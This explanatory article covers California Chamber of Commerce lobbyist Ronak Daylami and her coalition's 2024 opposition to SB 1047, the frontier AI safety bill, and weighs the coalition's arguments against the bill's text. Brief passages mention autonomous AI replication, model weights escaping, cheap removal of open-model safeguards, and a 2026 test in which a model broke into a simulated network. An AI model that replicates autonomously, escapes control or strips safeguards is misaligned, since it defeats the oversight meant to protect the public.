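# Ronak Daylami and the California Chamber of Commerce's opposition to SB 1047

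## Who Ronak Daylami is and what SB 1047 proposed

Ronak Daylami is a lawyer who lobbies California's state government for the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a statewide business group. In 2024 she led its opposition to Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill. The Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. CalChamber is separate from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that also opposed SB 1047.

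CalChamber opposed SB 1047 through a coalition of trade associations. The coalition's objections were specific enough to check against the bill's text and later events.

### Career

Daylami studied political science at the University of California, Berkeley, and law at UC Hastings. According to her CalChamber staff biography, *Ronak Daylami*, she worked at the Office of the State Chief Information Officer under Governor Schwarzenegger and at the California Department of Technology under Governor Brown. The March 2024 text of SB 1047 would have created a new regulator within the Department of Technology.

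For nearly six years, Daylami was senior counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where she handled civil rights, securities law and tort liability (the law on who pays for harm). She later became chief consultant, the senior staff adviser, to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. She advised its chairman, Ed Chau, a joint author of the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, during that law's negotiation and passage. She then joined the law firm Nielsen Merksamer as senior counsel in its government law section. In March 2022, CalChamber hired her as a policy advocate specialising in privacy.

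CalChamber made Daylami its vice president for privacy, cybersecurity and emerging technologies in October 2025. In December 2025, Newsom named her to his new California Innovation Council, which advises the state on technology policy. According to CalChamber, she sits on the council's working group on technology, economic development and workforce. The appointment came more than a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and is not evidence that her arguments caused the veto.

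Daylami had once advised the Senate Judiciary and Assembly Privacy committees as a staff member, and both heard SB 1047 in 2024. She lobbied against the bill, signing a letter to Senate Judiciary in March and testifying before Assembly Privacy in June. Neither committee recorded a vote against it.

### How a lobbyist works on a California bill

A bill goes through one or more policy committees in each house, and through an appropriations committee if it costs money, before the full house votes. Lobbyists write to each committee in turn. Each letter's heading gives the organisation's position, the version of the bill and the hearing date, so a new amendment or committee requires a new letter. CalChamber (2024) wrote to Senate Judiciary on 26 March about the text of 20 March. A further coalition letter, posted on the website of the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024),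 went to Senate Appropriations on 8 May about the text of 30 April.

Committee staff draw on these letters for the written analysis prepared for a bill's hearing, so a good letter can reach more people than anything its author has time to say aloud. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), reproduced most of a paragraph from the March letter and partly agreed with it.

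In *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a hearing transcript published by the news organisation CalMatters, the chairman, Thomas Umberg, allows each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each. Everyone else may give only a name, an affiliation and a position, which he calls "me too" testimony. The Assembly committees worked in much the same way. CalMatters' transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) records that Daylami was one of the two main opposition witnesses on 18 June, while representatives of TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had both joined the March letter, only registered their opposition.

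Daylami declared "strong opposition" to SB 1047. BSA, a software trade group, was "opposed unless amended", meaning it would withdraw its opposition if the bill's author made the changes it named.

Before a floor vote, lobbyists circulate a floor alert, a brief sheet of arguments that ends with the vote they want. CalChamber sent its *Floor Alert* (2024) in August, asking legislators to vote no on SB 1047. Once both houses have passed a bill, lobbyists turn to the governor. The *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) from SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is dated 30 August, one day after the Legislature's last vote.

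Daylami signed the March letter on behalf of eight organisations, including CalChamber, and listed a representative for each. The others included advertisers, manufacturers, market researchers, software companies and the Civil Justice Association of California. Because all eight had to accept the text, the letter is good evidence of their common position but poor evidence of which argument mattered most to any one of them. Daylami probably drafted it, since the reference initials at the foot are hers and CalChamber (2024) gave her as its staff contact on the bill. But she wrote as an advocate for members and allies, so the letter does not reveal what she privately believed.

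### The bill as it stood in March 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 and amended it on 20 March. The coalition first opposed the March text, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces along with the bill's history.

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It was also covered if its developer had used enough computing power to expect it to perform about as well as, or better than, such a model would have in 2024 on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Wiener wanted this second criterion so that the law would keep pace with more efficient training. Senate Judiciary Committee staff found it unclear because the bill did not say who would choose the benchmarks.

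President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, used the same figure of 10^26 operations. Wiener put the largest models of early 2024 at about 10^25, a tenth as much. He argued that average performance rises predictably with computing power but performance on any individual task is harder to predict, so nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation without testing for them. This is a reasonable argument for using size to decide who must test, but a weaker one for treating size as a measure of danger, because a dangerous ability is itself an individual task. Both the coalition and Newsom later objected to using size as a measure of danger.

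The duties depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". It had one if people could use it to bring about any of these harms, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be criminal in a human
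- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on new data).

Before training a new covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A developer could also use a simpler route if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and be no more capable in general, than a model that had already passed or a smaller one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then had to certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury. The bill excused a good-faith error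 if the developer reported it within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it met certain conditions. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the means for a full shutdown, and follow industry practice and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the new state regulator. It also had to write a safety and security protocol specifying which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. The text forbade training only if an unreasonable risk of one of the listed "critical harms" remained despite these measures.

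After training a model and before releasing it, the developer tested it and could make the determination then. If the developer did not make the determination, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent anyone from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. It also had to set requirements for anyone who built derivatives, and ensure as far as reasonably possible that people could trace a harmful act to the model and its user. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year. The developer's duties extended to what other people did with the model after release, and this became one of the coalition's main complaints.

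SB 1047 defined "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The definition did not explicitly require this person to be the developer, so people could dispute whether it covered copies that others had downloaded. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), the unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, and sustained unsafe behaviour that no user had requested.

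Developers would have sent reports and certificates to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the Department of Technology. The division would have issued standards, accredited outside bodies to check compliance, published anonymised incident reports, advised the Attorney General and charged fees to cover its costs. It would not have licensed models. Instead, developers would have assessed their own models and been held accountable for those assessments afterwards.

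The bill also covered operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking. At that speed, a cluster running at full capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach the covered-model threshold of 10^26 operations. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record the customer's identity, means of payment and internet addresses, and to assess whether the customer meant to deploy such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut the system down in an emergency.

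SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a developer for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could have awarded damages to people harmed by a violation. It could also have ordered the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations to the Attorney General.

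### The sponsors' case

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it and works with the legislator who carries it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth movement that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020.

The Center for AI Safety based its argument on the risk of catastrophe. It cited METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced models, which had warned that it was "no longer obvious" that systems beyond GPT-4 and Claude could not replicate on their own or cause catastrophic harm. The sponsors did not claim that existing models were dangerous in this way, and Ari Kagan, who spoke for Economic Security California Action at the June hearing, said that they were not. He wanted rules in place before an accident happened.

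Economic Security California Action also wanted the bill to promote competition. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could favour some customers over others. The bill therefore required developers and cloud operators to publish uniform prices, and provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller companies.

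Revanur and Kagan pointed out that the leading companies had already promised to do similar safety work voluntarily. Kagan thought that if safety depended on promises alone, careful companies would fall behind their competitors. Wiener added that nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years, or how much pressure they would face to make a profit, and that Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s apart from the TikTok ban. The companies' promises make it hard to argue that safety testing is impossible. They are weaker support for this particular bill, since a company may be willing to test a model and still object to certifying the result under penalty of perjury.

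### Passage and veto

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August, so the votes below were not all on the same text. The counts come from CalMatters' copy of the Legislature's bill history, except the count for 6 May, which comes from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). On that day Senate Appropriations moved the bill to its suspense file, where it holds costly bills for a later decision. LegiScan's other counts match CalMatters' up to 2 July. The dates of final passage match those in the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

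Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August. Six of the nine senators had not voted in May, and only two, Becker and Ochoa Bogh, switched from yes to no. The bill passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

| Date (2024) | Stage | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced in the Senate | – |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
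| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations Committee, to suspense file | 7–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
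| 29 August | Senate floor, agreement to Assembly amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Presented to the governor | – |
| 29 September | Vetoed by the governor | – |

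## The letters to the Senate committees, March to May 2024

The coalition wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March 2024 and to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May. Legislators amended SB 1047 three times between the two letters, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), but the coalition reused most of the March letter in May. It added a response to the amendments and an argument about the state budget. The California Land Title Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group joined the second letter, bringing the number of signatories to ten.

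In both letters, the coalition argued that lawmakers should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and that federal agencies were already dealing with the largest models. Most of its detailed objections concerned the wording of particular clauses.

### The computing threshold

The coalition objected to both criteria in the definition of a covered model. It predicted that the first, a threshold of 10^26 operations, would "become obsolete within a year", and it called size a poor measure of risk because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The second criterion covered models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and the coalition complained that nobody could tell which models those were.

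The prediction about the threshold has largely come true, though perhaps later than the coalition expected. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes training done after a model's initial training on text. A reply to that post points out that, because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the largest ones could have used more.

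A law that counted only operations would therefore not have covered most of a leading developer's models in 2026. This evidence comes from one company and is too late to show that the threshold was already obsolete by March 2025. It also does not settle the coalition's other point about size. Developers can now build frontier models with less computing power, but that does not show that small models are more dangerous than the largest ones.

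The second criterion could have covered these models, since a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 would easily match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But its standard of comparison stayed fixed at 2024, a weakness the coalition did not mention. As training became cheaper, the criterion would have covered more and more models, including those of small companies.

The coalition was right that the criterion was unclear. The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), left the choice of benchmarks to industry best practice and standards bodies. The amendment of 20 March removed that wording, which made the criterion less clear. After committee staff criticised the gap, Wiener promised to clarify the criterion.

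At the Judiciary hearing on 2 April, the committee's chairman, Thomas Umberg, said he had heard that the computing measure would soon be out of date. He asked whether the Frontier Model Division could be allowed to change it. Wiener was willing to discuss this but defended the flexible wording. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said, "if we're too precise, then we lock ourselves in."

The criterion was still in the amended text of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In June, the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed letting the division update the definition starting in 2027. The bill that the Legislature sent to the governor had no performance criterion. Until 2027, it would have covered a newly trained model only if the training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100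 million. After that, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the cost requirement would have remained.

Removing the criterion addressed the coalition's complaint about vagueness but made its complaint about obsolescence more serious. The coalition had not asked for a lower threshold or a different measure, and a different measure is hard to find. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replied that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

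### The "catch-22"

In March the coalition made its most serious accusation, that SB 1047 would stop developers from training frontier models at all. It argued that a developer had to make a positive safety determination before training a model, but could make one only by testing the model, which required training it first. The coalition called this "a perpetual catch-22".

The first step was wrong. Section 22603 required a developer to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination" before training. If it could not, the developer could still train the model under the precautions in subdivision (b), and subdivision (c) let it try again afterwards. The February text had the same structure, so the coalition was not relying on an older version of the bill.

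Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the argument in their analysis and rejected it. They expected that most developers would not be able to make the determination before training, and noted that the bill let those developers go ahead with safeguards in place.

The coalition seems to have dropped the argument soon afterwards. Ronak Daylami did not repeat it when she testified on 2 April, and CalChamber left it out of its own summary of the letter that week. In May the coalition deleted the passage and wrote that a developer without the exemption must meet "the exact same requirements" as one that could not make a positive safety determination. Those requirements would have had no purpose if such a developer could not train its model. The coalition still opened the May letter by stating that the bill required developers to make a positive safety determination before training.

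A narrower version of the objection is stronger. The bill did forbid training a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, and a developer would have had to judge that risk before the model existed. Jess Meyers of the Chamber of Progress, the other main opposition witness on 2 April, came closer to this point when she said that developers would have to anticipate risks before they knew what a model could do. The bill required a reasonable judgement, which developers could have based on smaller models and their planned safeguards. But neither the bill nor the staff analysis explained how much risk was unreasonable.

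### Capabilities that outsiders bring out

The coalition objected to the clause that counted capabilities a model showed only after outside experts had modified it. It argued that this made developers responsible for models that third parties had "essentially" jailbroken by getting around their safeguards. In March it added that developers could not certify a model as safe from "any possibility" of being hazardous once someone had removed its protections.

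The clause makes more sense as an instruction for testing. A safeguard can hide a dangerous ability without removing it, and someone who steals or downloads a model can disable the safeguard. Testing only the protected model would therefore reveal little about what that person could do with it, so the bill required each developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests would include modifications by outside experts.

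The coalition also overstated the standard. Developers had to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, which is less strict than ruling out any possibility of one. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored a foreseeable risk or a weakness in its testing. The bill also gave some guidance on which risks were foreseeable, counting those that another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had identified by the time of release. When the coalition described the harms, it mentioned weapons and threats of "comparable severity" but left out the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crime.

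The Chamber's criticism of the remaining terms was fairer. The bill did not specify how close a model could come to a hazardous capability, or how large a "reasonable margin for safety" had to be. Committee staff wrote that so many of the bill's definitions and standards relied on reasonableness that the bill might be hard to interpret.

Staff also agreed that the duty to follow "covered guidance" was arguably too vague. This guidance included industry best practices, the views of academic and non-profit experts, and standards from unnamed organisations. Wiener had deliberately left the list open because the field was changing. The April amendments removed the experts and the standards organisations, and limited the rest to guidance on managing the risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. In May the coalition dropped its complaint about standards organisations without acknowledging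 the change, but still objected to "industry best practices".

### Incident reports and cloud customers

The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents, including a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. The coalition objected that the bill did not define "unsafe", so developers would have to guess what to report.

This was a good objection to the March text. In April Wiener narrowed the clause to behaviour that "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used". In its May letter, the coalition quoted the old wording and repeated the objection.

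The coalition also argued that the reporting duty was incompatible with open-source release, because a developer would have to monitor everything that other people did with its model. The reporting clause did not require such monitoring. Its 72-hour deadline began when the developer learned of an incident, or learned facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and a developer that had published its model might never learn of many incidents. But the list of incidents included "malicious use" and the "escape" of a model's weights, terms that fit poorly with a model that anyone may download and change.

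For cloud companies, the coalition's main question was who "operates" a computing cluster. It could be the owner of the machines, the owner of the software that runs them, or the customer who controls a rented part of the system. Neither the committee's analysis nor the April amendments resolved this. The coalition also objected to making operators collect customers' personal data and predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model".

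Wiener compared these checks to the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, and wanted them to keep powerful systems away from malicious actors and foreign adversaries. The checks applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, so ordinary cloud customers would not have noticed them. The wording was still awkward, because the checks were triggered by computing power sufficient for training, but the operator had to assess whether the customer meant to deploy a model, which could happen later and on another company's machines.

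The coalition called the operator's emergency shutdown duty a "kill switch". But a full shutdown would have applied only to a covered model and its derivatives, so an operator would not have had to switch off a whole data centre.

### Penalties

The coalition called the penalties "excessively harsh". Wiener said training a model above the threshold would cost more than $100 million. If a developer had spent $100 million on a model, excluding labour, a court could have fined it up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. Staff salaries would not have raised these limits.

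A company able to spend $100 million on one model could probably pay these large sums. An order to delete the model would have cost it far more, but the bill allowed such orders only in cases of harm or imminent threat, a condition the coalition partly acknowledged.

The coalition also argued that nobody could be certain enough about a safety determination to certify it under penalty of perjury. The certificate concerned what a developer could *reasonably* exclude, which does not require certainty. However, the bill's protection for good-faith errors would not have covered a developer that discovered its mistake a year after release, because the developer would have missed the 30-day deadline for reporting it.

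### The Senate hearings

Daylami was the first opposition witness at the Judiciary hearing on 2 April. She told the senators that CalChamber's main concerns were about "workability", and mentioned the undefined terms, developers' liability for other people's misuse, and the requirements for computing clusters. She did not propose replacement wording, and neither letter contained any.

Umberg wanted the opponents to put more in writing. "We've only gotten two letters in opposition," he said, although he had received "a bazillion phone calls". The staff analysis lists two opponents, the coalition and the Chamber of Progress. When Meyers argued that the bill would favour large companies over new ones, Umberg asked her for "actual language" to fix the problem. Wiener said he did not accept that the problem existed.

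Umberg, a lawyer, had concerns of his own about the drafting. He doubted that every part of the bill could take effect on 1 January 2025, and Wiener agreed to consider phasing in some parts if the safety tests started quickly. Wiener addressed several of the chairman's other points in the text of 16 April:

| Umberg's concern on 2 April | Text of 16 April |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General had to sue on "reasonable cause", which the bill did not define | The Attorney General could choose to sue after finding a violation |
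| A company that was 1 percent at fault might have to pay all the damages | The bill no longer had its own general rule on shared liability |
| The protection for good-faith errors seemed to conflict with the rule on unreasonable determinations | A good-faith error reported in time did not count as unreasonable |
| The bill did not provide for punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer beyond the victim's loss | Courts could award punitive damages |
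| A state agency would develop jury instructions, which is normally the Judicial Council's job | The council could decide whether to adopt the agency's draft |

Deleting the rule on shared liability may have made little practical difference. Wiener told the next committee that he deleted it because existing law already let courts make one defendant pay for the others, and that he wanted that law to apply.

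That committee, Governmental Organization, met on 23 April, and Ben Golombek spoke for CalChamber, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). He said he was filling in for an unnamed colleague who was "caught in another Committee". This was probably Daylami, since parts of his statement match her earlier testimony word for word. Like her, he criticised the term "positive safety determinations", which the bill had stopped using a week earlier. He also said the state should wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work.

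Some senators had doubts about the bill but did not accept the coalition's case. Senator Dave Min, who had a background in banking, worried that the Frontier Model Division would be too weak, whereas the coalition thought its remit would be too broad. Min said California paid its regulators less than the federal government did and might not attract the experts it needed. He voted for the bill but advised Wiener to limit it to what the state could do well. Senator Scott Wilk had abstained in the Judiciary Committee because he found the subject difficult. After reading more about AI, he told the April hearing that he would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation" and would support the bill.

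### The May letter and the amendments

The coalition's May letter addressed the text of 30 April, but several of the changes it discussed were already in the text of 16 April. Most visibly, the "positive safety determination" had been renamed the "limited duty exemption". The bill also now provided that developers "may", rather than "shall", decide whether a model qualified.

The coalition called this "a distinction without a difference", pointing out that the two definitions were almost identical and that a developer without the exemption had the same duties as before. It was mostly right. The amendment let developers skip the question before training, but those that did still had to take every precaution. The new name did describe the clause better, since the old one sounded like a safety certificate that every model needed, which was how the coalition had read it in March.

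The coalition considered other amendments more substantial and thought two of them made the bill worse. One allowed punitive damages. Umberg had raised the subject, telling Wiener that courts could not award them unless the bill authorised them. Wiener thought they should be available against someone who deliberately built a model to cause a disaster.

The other was an expansion of the Frontier Model Division's work. By 1 July 2026 the division would have to publish guidance on the technical thresholds for covered models and for the exemption, and update it at least every two years. This was an odd complaint, because the coalition had objected that developers could not tell which models were covered. A complaint about timing would have been better, because developers might have waited 18 months for the guidance if the law had taken effect in January 2025.

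The coalition criticised two further additions. One required safety protocols to explain how testing would address the possibility that someone might use a model to create another dangerous one. The other required companies to have an internal channel through which employees could report violations anonymously, and to provide monthly updates on each report. The coalition noted that the bill did not say when the updates could stop, so a company might have to send them forever about a problem it had already solved, though a short amendment could have fixed this.

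The coalition added a financial argument in its letter to the Appropriations Committee, which considers the cost of bills. It estimated that SB 1047 would cost the state tens of millions of dollars, partly for the new division and CalCompute, and warned of lost tax revenue if investment went elsewhere. It gave no calculation for either claim. The committee passed the bill on 16 May, and legislators amended it again the same day.

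## Testimony, amendments and the veto, June to September 2024

SB 1047 passed the Senate in May and went to the Assembly, where the privacy committee rewrote much of it for a hearing on 18 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed deleting the limited duty exemption, which the coalition had attacked since March under this name and an earlier one. Every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol before training and assess the model's risks before releasing it. From 2028, each developer would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. A new five-member board would supervise the Frontier Model Division. Developers would have to consider the division's guidance but not necessarily follow it.

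### The June hearing

Ronak Daylami told the committee that CalChamber was still reading the amendments. She called them "the most substantial changes to the bill to date" and said they gave the bill a more straightforward structure. But she said they did little to address CalChamber's main concerns, which were the size thresholds, the penalties, the shutdown requirement and developers' liability for other people's misuse. She also objected to the division's new power to change the threshold.

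Daylami argued that a developer might have to shut down harmless products built on its model. The bill's wording supported her concern, because its definition of a full shutdown did not distinguish dangerous uses from safe ones. However, the bill only required developers to be able to shut a model down, and let them specify in their own protocols when they would do so. A court could order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

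Daylami gave more weight to liability. She said the committee could not consider the safety assessment separately from the penalties attached to it, and that together they amounted to "a roundabout regulation of the technology itself". Wiener also thought the opponents' fundamental objection was to liability.

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked the opponents what would happen if the bill slowed development. Daylami worried that businesses would develop AI in "states next door" that had no such rules. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring", because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they trained their models. The final bill's definition of a developer did not depend on location, which supports his point about relocation. But it also did not mention doing business in California, so courts might have had to decide how far the law reached.

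Irwin also asked what safety testing involved. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, said his organisation took no position on legislation. He estimated that testing the models then available took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. That would be a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a $100 million model. Painter's estimate is good evidence against the claim that testing was unworkable, but it excluded the cost of audits, security and lawsuits, and he warned that costs would vary between companies.

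The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked why companies opposed SB 1047 when, as she read it, the European Union's AI Act would require much more of them. Daylami replied that CalChamber had not had time to compare the amended bill with the European law. She had been told that California's bill went further in some respects, but did not name any. Bauer-Kahan accepted that the amendments were very recent. CalChamber did not return to the comparison in its August floor alert or its September letter to the governor.

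Daylami added that the federal government was already acting on AI. When Bauer-Kahan asked which federal rules were enforceable, Daylami did not name one. According to CalMatters' transcript, she said CalChamber wanted "to see what comes out of that" and then decide whether California needed to build on it. She said it was too early to tell whether her members would support enforcement. This was a weak answer to the sponsors, who wanted a law because companies' existing safety commitments were voluntary.

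### The July hearing

Laura Bennett, not Daylami, testified for CalChamber when the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 July. Bennett introduced an analogy that the coalition used for the rest of the campaign. She compared SB 1047 to a law that would make engine designers certify that nobody could misuse their engines to build an unreasonably dangerous car, and then hold them "automatically liable" for any harm.

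Wiener answered that the bill did not require a guarantee and did not impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it acted reasonably. He then used the analogy to defend the bill, saying that a person who deliberately crashes a plane is responsible for the crash, but the law still requires manufacturers to follow safety procedures when they design the engine.

The other opposition witness was Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Databricks and three other companies. He predicted that if the bill passed, everyone would be using open-source models from overseas, probably from China, within a year. He also said that three of the six best open-source models were already Chinese, so the bill could not have been the only cause of such a shift. Stoica wanted the state to fund research into better tests first, and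 to require companies to use them only if public pressure failed. He said that nobody regulated cars in 1900. Wiener replied that a massive number of people had died by the time regulation came in the 1960s.

### The August amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee offering to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Wiener agreed to many changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They would no longer certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and they could record their specific tests before releasing a model instead of before training it.

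Daylami's objections from June fared unevenly in the bill that the Legislature passed:

| Objection on 18 June | Final text |
|---|---|
| The size threshold was arbitrary | Kept a threshold based on computing power and cost |
| A shutdown could affect harmless products | Covered only models and derivatives the developer controlled, but still did not exempt harmless uses |
| Developers were liable for other people's misuse | Excluded harms that the developer's work did not cause or "materially enable" |
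| Penalties were too severe | Allowed civil penalties for breaking the safety rules only after harm or an imminent threat |
| The Frontier Model Division could change the threshold | Abolished the division and gave this power to the Government Operations Agency, subject to the board's approval |

The coalition had objected to the perjury provision and the division since March, so it can claim some credit for these changes. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes the most important one, the limit on when the Attorney General could seek penalties, to a request from Anthropic. Anthropic also had more bargaining power because it had offered its support in return. In its floor alert of 23 August, the coalition told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, which left Wiener little reason to negotiate with it.

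In an August 2024 article, shortly before the amendments, CalChamber wrote that developers still had to make a "positive safety determination" before training. Legislators had renamed that requirement in April and deleted it in June.

### The veto request

On 6 September, Daylami signed a letter on behalf of fourteen organisations asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. The organisations included CalChamber, TechNet, the National Venture Capital Association and the Los Angeles and San Diego chambers of commerce. The letter repeated much of the floor alert, sometimes word for word (CalChamber, 2024).

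The letter also repeated the coalition's May estimate that SB 1047 would cost the state tens of millions of dollars. In May, that figure had included the cost of the Frontier Model Division, which legislators had since removed from the bill. The coalition now gave the same figure for lost tax revenue alone, again without showing a calculation.

Despite the letter's tone, the coalition said it would support a California executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on new federal safety standards. It argued that there was no reason to hurry, because SB 1047 regulated "a technology that does not yet exist" to prevent threats that did not appear imminent.

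Wiener had also said in June that, as far as anyone knew, no model was yet large enough for the bill to cover, but he expected such models soon. Just over two years after the letter, an OpenAI model broke into the hardest simulated company network at Britain's AI Security Institute in all 12 attempts. The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describe the results.

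### "Guarantee" and "automatically liable"

The coalition told Newsom that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, and would be automatically liable if someone did. Both claims were wrong. Under the reasonable-care standard, a court would have asked whether the developer had behaved as a sensible developer would. The final text required courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A careful developer could therefore have defended itself even after a disaster.

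The word "guarantee" did not fit the earlier text either. Brookings points out that the bill had said "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty.

The coalition undermined its claim that the bill demanded a guarantee when it asked, later in the letter, whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if some possibility of catastrophe remained. Under a law that demanded a guarantee, that question would not arise. The question was still fair, because the bill banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" without saying how much risk was unreasonable. The ban also did not mention reasonable care, so a developer might have worried about breaking the law even after taking every sensible precaution.

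The engine analogy has a similar flaw. The coalition assumed the engine was not defective, but SB 1047 was mainly about whether the developer had been careless in making or releasing its product. The bill also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm.

The analogy is more persuasive for models that anyone can download. The coalition gave the example of someone who trains a model further on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons data that its developer had left out. Under the bill, a person who spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power on such fine-tuning became the developer of a new model. Cheaper changes did not transfer responsibility, and Brookings reports that determined users could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

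The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy that someone altered for a few dollars seems to fall outside the definition. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the June version had no minimum cost. A court might still have found that the original model materially enabled harm caused by such a copy. The bill also required the original developer to explain in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of later modifications. Developers of open models therefore had reason to worry about downstream use, even though the bill did not make them automatically liable for it.

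Wiener's main reply was that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under existing tort law, as he wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a July letter to the two investment firms. Under SB 1047, only the Attorney General could have sued, and only over the largest models, so the bill would have added relatively little liability. It also would not have reduced the liability developers already faced, as Wiener acknowledged in June when Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits.

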